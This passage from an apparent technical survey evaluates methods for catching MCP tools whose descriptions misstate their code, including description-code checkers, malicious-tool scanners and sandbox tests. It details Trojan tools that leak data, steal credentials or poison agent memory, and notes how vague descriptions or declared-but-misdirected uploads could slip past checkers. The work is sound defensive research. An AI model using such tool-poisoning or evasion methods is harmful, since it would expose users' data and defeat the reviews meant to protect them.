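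An overclaim usually makes a tool look more useful than it is without changing its risk class. The exception is a false promise of protection. If the description promises a confirmation step that the code lacks, a reader may choose a lower class.

Undeclared functionality is hard to separate from an undeclared side effect. A file search that also covers cloud storage sends the user's query to another computer, just as the upload does, but Shi and colleagues count it as extra functionality. This limits how well their totals for each type measure risk.

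### How DCIChecker examines a tool

DCIChecker never runs the tool. It works from the server's source code in five steps:

1. **Find the tool.** It searches the code for four common ways of registering a tool and records the name, schema, description and entry function, which is the function that runs when an agent calls the tool.
2. **Collect the code.** From the entry function it follows calls to other functions in the same project, to a depth of three. It leaves out routine library functions, such as those for arithmetic and text formatting.
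3. **Extract sensitive calls.** It lists calls that can use the network, start other programs, change files or read environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. It keeps fixed arguments, such as a web address written into the code, and puts a placeholder where the program works out the value while running.
4. **Ask in both directions.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the description and the collected code twice, with two different prompts. One asks whether they are consistent and the other whether they are inconsistent. Each answer gives a reason and, if there is a mismatch, its type.
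5. **Arbitrate.** If both answers carry the same label, the label stands. If they differ, even if only about the type, a third prompt gives the model both sets of reasons. It tells the model to read the description and code afresh, ignore trivial differences and decide.

Shi and colleagues ask twice because language models tend to go along with how a question is framed. If asked whether the file-search tool matches its description, a model might say yes, since the code does search local files by name. The model is more likely to notice the upload, which step 3 also lists separately, when it is asked to look for an inconsistency.

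They chose the depth of three after measuring how far tools' calls extend. Of the 9,975 tools with a reported depth, 63.3% used one layer of code, 21.2% used two, and 15.4% reached the third. At that limit 35,780 calls remained. Only 4.7% of these led to more functions in the same project, while 43.3% led to outside libraries, whose code DCIChecker does not collect. DCIChecker can therefore detect that a tool passes data to a library, but not what the library does with it. If a malicious release of postmark-mcp's email library had added the hidden copy, this method would not have detected it.

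Sensitive calls are common in ordinary software. DCIChecker found 7,562 of them in 4,479 tools, including 3,606 network calls. A tool that checks the weather has to contact a weather service, so a network call is suspicious only if the description gives no reason for it, which the language model judges.

### Prevalence

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tools extracted | 19,200 | 100% |
| Tools with no description | 2,170 | 11.30% of all tools |
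| Tools with a description to compare | 17,030 | 88.70% of all tools |
| Tools flagged as inconsistent | 1,907 | 11.20% of described tools, 9.93% of all tools |
| Servers with at least one flagged tool | 775 | 35.00% of 2,214 servers |

Shi and colleagues usually quote the 9.93%, which includes tools without a description in the denominator. The relevant figure for someone deciding whether to believe a description is 11.20%.

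Neither figure is the share of tools that would be put in too low a risk class because of their descriptions. Functional mismatches make up 75.2% of the flagged tools, and the largest type, at 35.40%, is the overclaim. Many descriptions advertise features that the developer perhaps planned but never wrote. Undeclared side effects account for the other 24.8%, or about 473 tools, which is 2.8% of the tools with a description. This 2.8% is closer to the share that matters for risk, but it is probably too low, because Shi and colleagues count each tool under one primary type. A tool that both overclaims and leaks data may therefore appear only among the overclaims.

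The mismatches were concentrated in a minority of servers. Of the 775 servers, 427 had just one flagged tool, while the 183 with three or more held 60.30% of all flagged tools. Mismatches within a server also tended to be of the same type. Among servers with several flagged tools, 66.01% of those tools belonged to the server's most common type, which Shi and colleagues tentatively attribute to shared templates and habits. Some of that share is automatic, because every server's most common type contains at least one tool. Because mismatches cluster, a reviewer can treat one as a reason to read the rest of the server. The pattern also fits carelessness better than deceit, since an author with something to hide needs only one misleading description.

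### A "local" converter and a missing confirmation

One of the flagged tools has the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", but its code uploads the PDF to an external service. OCR is text recognition, and Markdown is a simple text format. Shi and colleagues class this as an overclaim and a data leak because they read the description as promising conversion on the user's own machine. The developer could defend the description as true, since "local" describes the file. Either way, a classifier with only this text would probably rate the tool as a harmless local read, and a user could give it a medical report without knowing that the report leaves the machine.

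Another tool submits orders to the MAX exchange. According to its description, a prompt asks the user for explicit approval first, but the code submits the order directly. A classifier would still put the tool in a high risk class, since the description makes clear that it trades. The harm comes from the promised prompt, because a host could reasonably drop its own prompt as redundant, and then nobody would ask the user. The developer may have meant the host's prompt, although many hosts have none.

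According to a third description, the tool executes queries "safely" on a database of salaries, but its code accepts any database command without checking it and saves the changes. The terms "local", "safely" and "requires approval" all deny a risk, and these tools illustrate why a host should let a description raise a tool's risk class but never lower it.

Shi and colleagues decline to attribute intent to any developer. Some of their examples are hard to explain as deceit, such as a tool that is described as forecasting the weather but looks up exchange rates. Nobody gains from that error, and users would notice it the first time they asked for a forecast.

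### Comparison with other detectors

To test DCIChecker, Shi and colleagues built two sets of tools with known answers. For the set of real tools, they drew 200 that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two of the researchers judged each tool, and a third settled disagreements. In total, they found 197 inconsistent tools and 203 consistent ones.

The synthetic set started with 280 real tools that had clear, accurate descriptions, divided into seven groups of 40, one for each type. A language model wrote three inconsistent variants of each tool, and a person chose the best. The set contains the 280 originals and the 280 chosen variants.

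Shi and colleagues then ran five other programs on the inconsistent tools. The one most similar to their own is MCPDiff, an earlier checker that Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used in *Don't believe everything you read* to compare servers' documentation with their code. No runnable version suited the test, so Shi and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description. Agent Scan is Snyk's scanner for poisoned descriptions, and MCP-Shield is another scanner for MCP servers. Semgrep and Bandit search source code for insecure patterns.

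| Detector | Synthetic data leaks found (of 40) | All synthetic mismatches found (of 280) | Real mismatches found (of 197) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | 40 | 263 | 192 |
| MCPDiff, rebuilt | 38 | 112 | 90 |
| Agent Scan | 5 | 69 | 50 |
| Bandit | 31 | 58 | 34 |
| MCP-Shield | 1 | 8 | 21 |
| Semgrep | 9 | 12 | 5 |

Agent Scan found 5 of the 40 mismatches, which is unsurprising because it looks for suspicious text. Bandit found 31, but it checks only the code, so it would presumably raise the same alert for a tool whose author had openly declared the upload. The comparison gives no false-alarm rates for the five other programs, so it doesn't show how useful their alerts would be.

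The column for real tools also favours DCIChecker. Half of the 400 tools were in the set because DCIChecker had flagged them, and 192 of the 197 true mismatches came from that half, so another detector could do better than DCIChecker only on the other five. The synthetic set does not have this bias, and DCIChecker found more than twice as many mismatches as MCPDiff there too.

### What the second question adds

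Shi and colleagues also ran each of the two prompts alone. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Prompts used | Real mismatches found (of 197) | False alarms (of 203) | Synthetic mismatches found (of 280) | False alarms (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "is it consistent?" | 93 | 4 | 257 | 2 |
| Only "is it inconsistent?" | 197 | 53 | 278 | 77 |
| Both, with arbitration | 192 | 8 | 263 | 4 |

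On real tools, the same model with the same code found either fewer than half of the mismatches or all of them, depending on whether the prompt asked about a match or a mismatch. A host that only asked a model to confirm that a description matched its code could expect to miss many mismatches. The difference was much smaller on synthetic tools, whose mismatches a person had picked as good examples. Real mismatches are more open to interpretation, and the two prompts gave different answers for 38.25% of the real tools, compared with 13.39% of the synthetic ones.

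The prompt that looked for inconsistency flagged all 197 real mismatches. If the model answered the same way in the full system, the arbitration step dismissed the five that DCIChecker missed. Someone who cared more about misses than false alarms could skip arbitration and accept 53 false alarms instead of eight.

### How many mismatches DCIChecker misses

Shi and colleagues report a precision of 96.00% and a recall of 97.46%. Precision is the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent (192 of 200). Recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the program flags (192 of 197). The precision, unlike the recall, applies directly to the full collection, because the 200 flagged tools are a random sample of all the flagged ones.

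The test set contains equal numbers of flagged and passed tools, but DCIChecker flagged only 1,907 of the 17,030 described tools and passed the other 15,123. Each flagged tool in the test set therefore stands for about 9.5 tools in the collection, and each passed tool for about 76. The five misses were all passed tools, so together they stand for about 380 tools in the collection.

Shi and colleagues do not make this correction. The estimate below is a new calculation from their counts:

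$$\text{missed} \approx 15{,}123 \times \frac{5}{200} \approx 378, \qquad \text{found} \approx 1{,}907 \times \frac{192}{200} \approx 1{,}831,$$

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{1{,}831}{1{,}831 + 378} \approx 83\%.$$

The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only five misses in 200 tools. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate is about 0.8% to 5.7%, or 123 to 868 missed tools, which puts recall between roughly 68% and 94%. The published recall of 97.46% is above that range. The estimate also assumes that the researchers judged the tools correctly. DCIChecker had already labelled the tools they reviewed, and if its labels influenced them, both kinds of error would be more common than they found.

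Counting the missed tools raises the estimated prevalence of inconsistent descriptions from 11.20% to 13.0%, or about 2,209 of the 17,030 described tools. A described tool drawn at random has a 13.0% chance of being inconsistent, compared with 2.5% for one that DCIChecker has passed. A reader could not get nearly that much assurance from the description alone. But these figures hold for a population of mostly honest authors who never tried to fool the program.

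### Vague descriptions and hostile authors

DCIChecker did worst on ambiguous descriptions, finding 26 of the 40 synthetic ones, compared with at least 38 of 40 for every other type. This weakness is hard to avoid because a vague description makes no definite claim for the code to contradict. Any tool author could hide an upload without writing anything false, by making the description vague enough to include it.

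Some vagueness is harmless, and a checker that objected to all of it would be useless. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (2026) offers a workable test for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and often code that an agent loads to learn a new task. The test is whether the undeclared behaviour reaches something that the description gave no reason to expect. If a description offers to read local files and produce a summary report, and the code writes the report to a particular folder, the description is only less detailed than the code. If a description offers to read files and run a fixed analysis, and the code also reads an access key and sends it to an outside address, the omission crosses a security boundary.

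Even an honest author's description can be hard to match to the code because the two differ in level of detail. One sentence may cover a dozen functions, while a single function may do several of the things described. *SkillConsist* (2026), which compares the declared and implemented behaviours of skills, therefore lets one behaviour on either side match several on the other. Its evaluation used 633 human-reviewed skills.

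Shi and colleagues did not include the hardest test, which is a tool whose author knows about the checker and is trying to get past it. Their real tools came from public servers, and a language model wrote their synthetic mismatches. An author trying to evade the checker controls both the code and the description that the model reads, and has no reason to write code that is easy to follow. The reported recall therefore measures how well DCIChecker finds mismatches that nobody had hidden from it. How well code scanners handle tools built to do harm is a separate question.

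DCIChecker works only on Python code, which accounts for nearly 40% of working MCP servers, so it could not have checked postmark-mcp, a JavaScript package. It also needs the source code, which a host often cannot get for a remote service. It checks only the version it is given, so each update needs a new check. A poisoned description can still pass if it matches its own tool's code.

### Two broader counts

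MCPDiff covers more servers than DCIChecker, but in less detail. Li, Ma and colleagues applied it to 10,240 servers from several marketplaces. The program traces chains of function calls in a server's code, and a language model summarises what each chain does. The model also summarises the features listed in the README and manifest, the files that describe a project to people and to software. MCPDiff turns both sets of summaries into vectors and calculates what share of the code's features closely match a documented feature.

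| Share of the code's features that the documentation covers | Servers |
|---|---|
| All | 5,303 |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 |
| Less than 40% | 314 |

The often quoted "about 13%" comes from the bottom two rows. Its resemblance to Shi and colleagues' 11.20% is a coincidence, because the figures count different things. MCPDiff scores whole servers, ignores overclaims by design, and reads the README instead of the descriptions a model receives.

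This last difference changes what its examples mean. Li, Ma and colleagues point to longport-mcp, a brokerage's server whose documentation does not mention that it can submit and cancel orders. If the server offers these functions as tools, their names (one is `submit_order`) will appear in the tool list, where a classifier would see them. The omission would then mislead a person choosing a server more than it would mislead the host. Another example is a function in mcpx-py, a framework for developers, that can shut down any program on the machine. MCPDiff starts its analysis from every function that no other function calls, whether or not an agent can reach it as a tool, so this function may not be a tool at all. Li, Ma and colleagues do not report a test of MCPDiff's accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' test, the rebuilt version found 90 of 197 real mismatches.

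The data undermine the common shortcut of trusting popular servers. Among servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, 13.6% had documentation that covered less than 80% of their features. Among the 86 servers with 1,000 to 9,999 stars, 24.4% did. Extreme gaps were rarer among popular servers, and none of the 19 servers with 10,000 or more stars were in the group with the largest gaps. Large projects probably have more functions than their READMEs can list.

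Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, surveyed 10,831 servers that they had collected by March 2025. They looked for 18 kinds of defect in tool descriptions, with the language model gpt-4o-mini comparing the text with the code. Several of the defects overlap with Shi and colleagues' types:

| Defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong meaning for a parameter | 3,449 |
| Unclear boundaries | 1,137 |
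| Undeclared behaviour | 931 |
| Missing side effects | 773 |
| Behaviour that does not exist | 572 |

Wang and colleagues refer to such cases sometimes as servers and sometimes as tools, so the numbers can't safely be converted into rates. The numbers still show that developers got the meaning of a parameter wrong several times as often as they left out a behaviour or a side effect, which suggests haste. Wang and colleagues call the pattern "Code-First, Description-Last".

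They also tested whether better descriptions make a server more likely to be chosen. They took ten groups of five servers that did the same job, rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group, and had gpt-4o-mini choose a server for 100 requests per group. It chose the rewritten one 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The rewrites listed all side effects, so disclosing them did not prevent the advantage. This is encouraging for honest authors, although a host that ranks tools by risk could still penalise them. A deceptive author could gain the same advantage by polishing the description and not mentioning that the tool uploads data.

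### Why careless mismatches hide deliberate ones

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 tools come from deceptive authors, and that a checker catches all 100. If the checker also flags 11.2% of the honest tools, as it might if Shi and colleagues' servers were typical, that adds 11,189 flagged tools. A flagged tool then has a 0.9% chance of being deceptive, and a reviewer would have to examine more than 100 flagged tools, on average, to find a deceptive one. If honest authors were careful enough that the same checker flagged only 1% of their tools, the chance would be 9.1%.

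A reviewer could check only the tools with undeclared side effects, a group that includes 2.8% of honest tools. This would raise the chance that a flagged tool is deceptive to about 3.5%, provided that the group included every deceptive tool. It might not, because a tool like the converter that uploads its files is both an overclaim and a leak, and could be classified as an overclaim instead.

In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) tried to sort mismatches by intent across 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry, a public collection of agent skills. Using a list of 29 capabilities, they compared what each skill declared with what its code and instructions contained, and found at least one deviation in 80.0% of the skills. They then used rules and a language model to classify 163,754 deviations by cause, attributing 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to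 adversarial intent.

These are shares of deviations rather than skills, so one malicious skill with many deviations can add a good deal to the 18.9%. They are also inferred from the skill itself, which contains no record of why its author left something out. An author who forgot to mention an upload and one who chose not to mention it can publish identical files, so a classifier given only the files cannot distinguish the two cases, just as a classifier given only descriptions cannot distinguish two tools with the same description.

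The type of undeclared effect is a better guide to intent than the mere existence of a mismatch. Wu and colleagues attributed a high share of the undeclared chains that send data out of the machine to adversarial intent, compared with only 8% of those that read one file and write another. But even an alarming effect can be routine. Their largest group, with 11,870 deviations, consists of skills that send credentials over the network without disclosing it. Any skill that logs in to an online service has to send credentials, so many of these are likely to be ordinary logins that nobody thought to mention. A skill that steals credentials would be in the same group and would differ only in where it sends them.

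A registry doesn't have to judge intent if it refuses every tool whose description clearly doesn't match its code until the developer corrects the mismatch. Shi and colleagues recommend this to marketplaces, along with structured fields for declaring side effects. An honest developer would usually only have to edit a sentence. A deceptive one would have to disclose the effect and accept a higher risk class, remove the effect, or hide it better. As careless mismatches disappeared, each remaining one would be stronger evidence of deception. At 96% precision, about 76 of the 1,907 flagged tools would be false alarms, so developers would need a way to appeal. The registry would also have to reject vague descriptions, or developers could comply by saying less.

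## Code scanners tested on deliberately malicious tools

DCIChecker did well on tools whose developers had mostly not tried to hide anything. For *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 7,027 deliberately malicious tools, with harmful code written by a language model, and ran six existing detectors on them.

### Two kinds of malicious tool

The harmful code covers 13 behaviours, which Hu and colleagues group by the security property that each one breaks:

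- **Confidentiality (five):** sending the tool's inputs to a remote address, saving them in a local file for later theft, sending out local files, searching for stored passwords and keys, and misusing those keys.
- **Integrity (four):** planting records in the agent's memory or knowledge base, deleting files, deleting database records, and downloading an attacker's program.
- **Availability (four):** monopolising the processor, monopolising the graphics processor, stalling for more than a minute, and encrypting files.

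The first set contains 1,300 standalone tools, 100 for each behaviour, that do nothing but harm. The second contains 5,727 Trojan tools, which are real tools from public marketplaces with one harmful function added to each. The file-search tool that uploads the user's query is of this kind. The researchers ran 130 of the Trojan tools by hand, and every one did both its advertised job and the harm. The third set, used to measure false alarms, contains 4,846 unaltered tools from the same marketplaces, in 1,147 code repositories.

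The test is easier for scanners than a real attack would be, for two reasons. The harmful code runs on every call and sits in the tool's main function, where a reviewer would look first. Hu and colleagues also required the harmful functions to work and to differ from one another, but not to get past any scanner, whereas an attacker could try the open-source scanners before publishing.

### Error rates of six detectors

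Hu and colleagues publish miss rates for each behaviour and false-alarm rates for each category of tool. The overall rates below are averages calculated from those figures.

| Detector | Standalone tools missed | Trojan tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41.2% | 13.5% | 62.8% |
| Semgrep | 98.8% | 56.7% | 17.3% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59.1% | 63.1% | 37.7% |
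| Cisco MCP Scanner | 69.8% | 63.0% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85.4% | 62.7% | 36.1% |
| At least one of the six | 25.5% | 7.6% | 65.6% |

Hu and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct. The highest accuracy, 81.4%, came from flagging every item that at least one detector flagged. But flagging every test item would have scored 86.0%, because that is the share of items that are malicious tools.

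The miss rates for Trojan tools need to be read alongside the false alarm rates. Tencent A.I.G flagged 36.9% of the Trojan tools and 37.7% of the harmless repositories, and AntGroup MCPScan flagged 37.3% and 36.1%, so an alert from either is almost no evidence that somebody has tampered with a tool. The comparison is rough, because the Trojan rates are per tool and the false alarm rates are per repository. Some of the "harmless" tools could also be malicious, but two of the researchers read 200 of the flagged ones and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

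### Why they miss and why they over-report

**VirusTotal** submits a file to many antivirus engines, and Hu and colleagues counted an alarm from any one of them. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of malicious agent skills, attributes similar misses to signatures that depend on known strings, web addresses and file fingerprints. Newly written code matches no signature, and neither does harmless code, which explains VirusTotal's rates on both malicious and harmless code. Even the strongest outside scanner that *AgentTrap* tried flagged only 50 of 91 malicious tasks.

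**Bandit** searches Python code for insecure patterns, which harmful functions often contain. It caught 92% of the standalone tools that monopolise the processor but none of those that encrypt files. Legitimate programs contain the same patterns, so Bandit also flagged 76% of the repositories for software development tools. Its low miss rate on Trojan tools is largely due to alarms that code in the original tools would have triggered anyway.

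**Semgrep** also matches patterns. Hu and colleagues gave it an extra set of rules for malicious code, which look for disguised code and for code that a program builds while running. A function can delete a file without using either technique. For 12 of the 13 behaviours, Semgrep missed between 56% and 65% of the Trojan tools. The similar rates across behaviours suggest that it was reacting to the rest of the tool's code and not to the harmful part.

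**AntGroup MCPScan** combines taint analysis, which follows data from a sensitive source to a risky operation, with a language model's assessment. It caught 87% of the standalone tools that read a local file and send it away, but only 4% of those that send their own inputs away. It may have missed most of the second group because many legitimate online tools also send their inputs somewhere.

**Tencent A.I.G** uses a language model to look for a broad range of security risks in the code and its accompanying files. It caught some of the standalone malicious tools of every kind. Carelessly written honest tools also have security risks, so such a broad search will produce many alerts about tools that nobody meant to be harmful.

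**Cisco MCP Scanner** combines pattern matching with a language model. Cisco says one feature traces a tool's inputs through its code to sensitive operations, such as network calls, and checks whether what it finds matches the tool's documentation. Among standalone malicious tools, the scanner missed at most 7% for each of the four behaviours that contact an outside address and at least 91% for each of the other nine. Cisco's list of threats includes hidden network calls and file writes, but not tools that merely waste computing time.

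### Ten malicious tools among 10,000

An alert's usefulness also depends on how rare malicious tools are. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 16 in 10,000. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified two malicious servers among 1,672 from MCP marketplaces, or about 12 in 10,000. Both counts leave out any malicious tools the researchers missed.

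Suppose, then, that a registry holds 10,000 tools, each in its own repository, and that ten are Trojans. If a detector misses a share $m$ of the Trojans and flags a share $f$ of the harmless tools, the share of its alerts that are true is

$$\frac{10\,(1-m)}{10\,(1-m) + 9{,}990\,f}.$$

| Detector | Trojans found (of 10) | False alarms (of 9,990) | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0.03 | 0 | Almost no alerts |
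| Bandit | 8.6 | 6,271 | 0.14% |
| Semgrep | 4.3 | 1,725 | 0.25% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 3.7 | 3,763 | 0.10% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 3.7 | 61 | 5.7% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 3.7 | 3,606 | 0.10% |
| At least one of the six | 9.2 | 6,558 | 0.14% |

Only the Cisco scanner produces few enough alerts for a few people to read, about 65, but it misses six of the ten Trojans. If all ten Trojans sent the tool's inputs to a remote address, as the file-search tool does, it would find 8.6 of them on average, and about one alert in eight would be correct. Its false-alarm rate is estimated from only seven flagged repositories, so the true number of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 125.

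For at least half its alerts to be true, a detector that catches all ten Trojans can flag at most ten harmless tools, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The share of true alerts rises when malicious tools are more common. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco estimate that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of that registry. If 2,000 of the 10,000 tools were Trojans, 94% of the Cisco scanner's alerts would be true, but only 19.7% of Tencent A.I.G's, no better than choosing tools at random.

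### The same upload in a backup tool and in a weather tool

Better engineering could reduce many of these errors, but not all of them. Users install a backup tool to read their files and send them to a server. A weather tool that uses the same code to do this is stealing the files. A scanner that reads only code must treat the two tools alike, so it either flags the backup tool or passes the weather tool. As described earlier, a classifier that reads only descriptions likewise cannot distinguish tools that have the same description but different code.

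In the *MalTool* tests, the Cisco scanner missed 99 of the 100 standalone tools that save their inputs to a local file. When Hu and colleagues put the same functions into real tools, it missed only 9.5%. They say added code can be easier to catch because scanners already over-report on real tools and because the harmful lines stand out from the rest. The first reason hardly applies to the Cisco scanner, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. The scanner probably caught more of the added code because it conflicted with the tool's purpose. Writing to a file is consistent with a tool that does nothing else, but a tool for managing subscriptions has no evident reason to keep a second copy of each subscriber's details.

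Some of the standalone "misses" are therefore debatable, because a function that deletes a database record isn't evidently malicious without a stated purpose to compare it against.

Malware researchers have looked for features of code that can stand in for its purpose. According to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), GuardDog, a scanner for software packages, treats an unbroken path from sensitive data to the network as partial evidence of malice and keeps a list of patterns known to be legitimate. But a backup tool also contains such a path. *PyFEX* (2026) distinguishes sensitive actions that the user controls from those that an attacker controls, and reports that scanners that do not run the code often fail to tell them apart. By this distinction, an address fixed in the code would be suspicious, like the one in the line added to postmark-mcp, but an honest weather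 tool also has the address of its weather service fixed in the code. *MalTotal* (2026), a detector that uses a language model to judge code, attributes some of its false alarms to harmless but risky programs whose code is ambiguous.

The scanner therefore needs a statement of what the tool is for, and the one it has is the tool author's description. Cisco argues that rules alone cannot determine whether a network call is malicious or expected. Hu and colleagues likewise suggest that future detectors examine code and description together.

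A hostile author can make an upload look proper only by declaring it, which raises the risk class that a reader of the description would assign. The file-search tool would have to become an "online file search", and a host that asks users to approve outgoing data would then do so. A scanner that compares code with descriptions would still miss an author who declares the upload and lies only about who receives it. If a backup tool sends its copies to a thief, the code matches the description, and the user approves the transfer because a backup requires one.

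### Classing effects without asking about purpose

One reply to this argument is that a host only needs to detect whether a tool uploads data, not whether the upload is theft. It can then ask the user, who knows what the tool is supposed to do. The scanner therefore has to find effects but not judge them. Its result doesn't depend on the wording of the tool's description, so it can serve as $b$, the class based on independent evidence, which a description may raise but not lower.

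The cost is the number of tools that would require approval. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, got 37,288 MCP servers running and sorted their roughly 370,000 tools by capability:

| Capability | Share of tools | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 21.03% | High |
| Creating, changing or deleting local files | 9.91% | High |
| Running commands or scripts | 6.72% | High |
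| Fetching information from remote sources | 47.21% | Medium |
| Reading local information | 7.76% | Medium |
| Supplying prompts | 1.05% | Medium |
| Other, such as arithmetic | 6.33% | Low |

If the host required approval only for tools at the high level, 37.7% of tools would need it. Even that figure depends partly on judging a tool's purpose, because tools that fetch data also send some. A forecast tool sends the name of a city and a search tool sends the query, and these requests count as fetching because of what they are for. If the host required approval for every tool that contacts the network, changes files or runs commands, the share would rise to 84.9%.

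These shares count tools, not calls, so they do not show how many approval prompts a user would see in a working day. A host could reduce the number by asking once per tool, but a single approval of network access would also have covered the hidden copies sent by postmark-mcp. Classifying tools by effect works well for the file-search tool, but it does little against a tool that uses the same capability for both its legitimate work and its harm.

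### Scanners and tests with better results

The scanners also perform poorly on servers from the open internet. Chen and colleagues ran eight scanners, including the three MCP-specific ones tested in *MalTool*, on 37,288 live servers. Of these servers, 96.89% were flagged by at least one scanner and none by all eight. When the researchers checked alerts from 100 flagged servers, an average of 45.53% were correct. On 38 servers with publicly recorded vulnerabilities, the scanners found 24.17% of the cases. These figures concern accidental flaws in honestly written servers, so they are not comparable with Hu and colleagues' rates.

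These results show that a scanner's error rate can vary widely. Cisco's scanner flagged 26.5% of Chen and colleagues' servers, but 0.6% of Hu and colleagues' harmless repositories. The likely reason, according to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), is that one of the scanner's components classifies tools by their descriptions instead of their code, and so labels legitimately powerful tools unsafe.

*VIPER-MCP* reports much better results for its own method, which traces data through the code and then checks each suspected vulnerability by running the server. The method raised no false alarms on 130 harmless servers and missed 10 of 130 vulnerable ones. Zero false alarms in 130 servers is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, or about 200 false alarms in 10,000 harmless tools. The method also looks for accidental weaknesses, so it could miss a tool that openly uploads its input by design.

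Several tests use malicious agent skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) has 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, and *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) has 80 malicious and 60 harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on skills from sources not used in its training data.

| Test | Detector | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MalSkillBench* | Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
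| *MalSkillBench* | Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| *MalSkillBench* | VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco Skill Scanner | 91% | 55% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco scanner, local behavioural mode | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Classifier based on word frequencies | 95.6% | 62.4% |

Every detector in the table that finds most of the malicious skills also flags more than a third of the harmless ones. Cisco's product appears at both ends of the range, depending on its settings and the test set. A detector's recall is of little use to a registry without the false-alarm rate from the same run.

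The best result outside a laboratory comes from *MalSkills* (2026), which tested a detector on 150,108 public skills. The detector flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious, so nearly two-thirds of its alerts were correct. The 220 false alarms were about 0.15% of all the skills scanned, close to the 0.1% needed in the registry example. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the detector missed, but it found 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that already ran security checks.

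Two other detectors scored well on balanced test sets. Connor, built by Huang and colleagues, works out what each tool is meant to do, runs the tool in a simulated host and looks for steps that depart from that intent. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.6% on a set that included 114 malicious servers the researchers had built themselves. IntelGuard, which checks code against a knowledge base of earlier attacks, reached 95.98% on ordinary npm packages. SocketAI, another detector that uses a language model, missed more than half of the malicious packages.

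High F1 scores fall quickly when malicious tools are rare. The npm test had 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. A detector with 96% precision and recall on that test would have flagged about 3.5% of the harmless packages. At that rate, scanning 10,000 tools, ten of them malicious, would produce about 350 false alarms and about ten true ones.

### Remote services

Hu and colleagues took their real tools only from public Python repositories, and they note that static analysis cannot be used on a tool offered without its source code. That rules it out for many of the remote services that make up nearly half the official registry. When there is no source code, Cisco directs users to its scanner's other engines, which include pattern rules and analysis by a language model. These engines have little to examine except the names, schemas and descriptions that the tool's author wrote, so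 they can detect little wrong with a harmful service that has an ordinary description.

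## Comparing descriptions with network traffic and observed behaviour

Code scanners need a tool's source code and infer from it what the tool would do. A reviewer can instead run the tool and record what it does, which is called dynamic analysis. Hu and colleagues describe the usual set-up as a sandbox with simulated user data and a simulated agent.

A test run yields a set of observed effects, $\Psi_{\text{obs}}$, which is a subset of the actual effects, $\Psi_{\text{act}}$. Even if the description discloses every observed effect, the reviewer cannot tell from the run whether the tool has other effects that the test calls did not trigger.

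### Running the file-search tool in a sandbox

Suppose the tool described as "Search local files by name" runs on the user's own machine. A reviewer could test it in five steps:

1. **Isolate the server.** The reviewer installs it in a container or virtual machine that holds no real data.
2. **Plant test data.** The reviewer creates a folder of invented files and puts unique strings, known as canaries, in the files, the environment variables and the search query. Each string is different, so if one turns up somewhere else, the reviewer knows where it came from.
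3. **Start the server without calling a tool.** Many programs check for updates when they start, and this step separates those connections from the tool's own.
4. **Call the tool.** The reviewer fills in the arguments from the schema and logs every file the server changes, every process it starts and every connection it attempts.
5. **Compare the log with the description.** For each effect, the reviewer asks whether the description gave a reason to expect it.

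*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox of this kind, which runs real MCP servers for services such as email, Notion and Git. One component logs processes and open ports, and another intercepts the requests the servers send to outside services.

For the file-search tool, the log would look like this:

| Observed effect | Expected from the description? |
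|---|---|
| Reads the file names in the test folder | Yes |
| Returns the matching names | Yes |
| Opens an encrypted connection to an unfamiliar address | No |

The connection shows that the description is incomplete, but not what the tool sent. To find out, the reviewer can route the traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, then search for the canary from the query. If the sandbox blocks the connection instead, the log contains only the address that the server tried to reach.

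With a log, reviewers also don't need to argue about wording. For the "local" PDF converter, a connection carrying the document's canary would show that the document leaves the machine, whatever the author meant by "local". Reviewers still have to judge whether a connection matters, because an update check and a theft can both appear as one line in the log.

### Declared and observed connections in 33 repositories

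Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, compared the declared and observed network use of public MCP servers. Their program, SandScope, mainly checks whether data from files, environment variables or arguments reaches the text that the model reads, but it also records signs of network activity.

The researchers took the 100 MCP repositories with the most GitHub stars, after removing development kits, documentation and lists. They could attempt to run 91 of these, and 35 completed a first scan. A second, deeper scan worked for 33 of those 35.

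In the second scan, SandScope ranked each server's tools by their names, descriptions and schemas, skipped those that sounded destructive, and called the rest with simple arguments. It put a canary in text fields, gave the path of a planted file where a tool asked for a file path, and set yes-or-no fields to true. The server author's wording therefore influenced which tools SandScope tested.

SandScope also used each tool's name, description and schema to label what the tool could do. It counted a repository as declaring network use if at least one tool had a label that implied contact with outside services.

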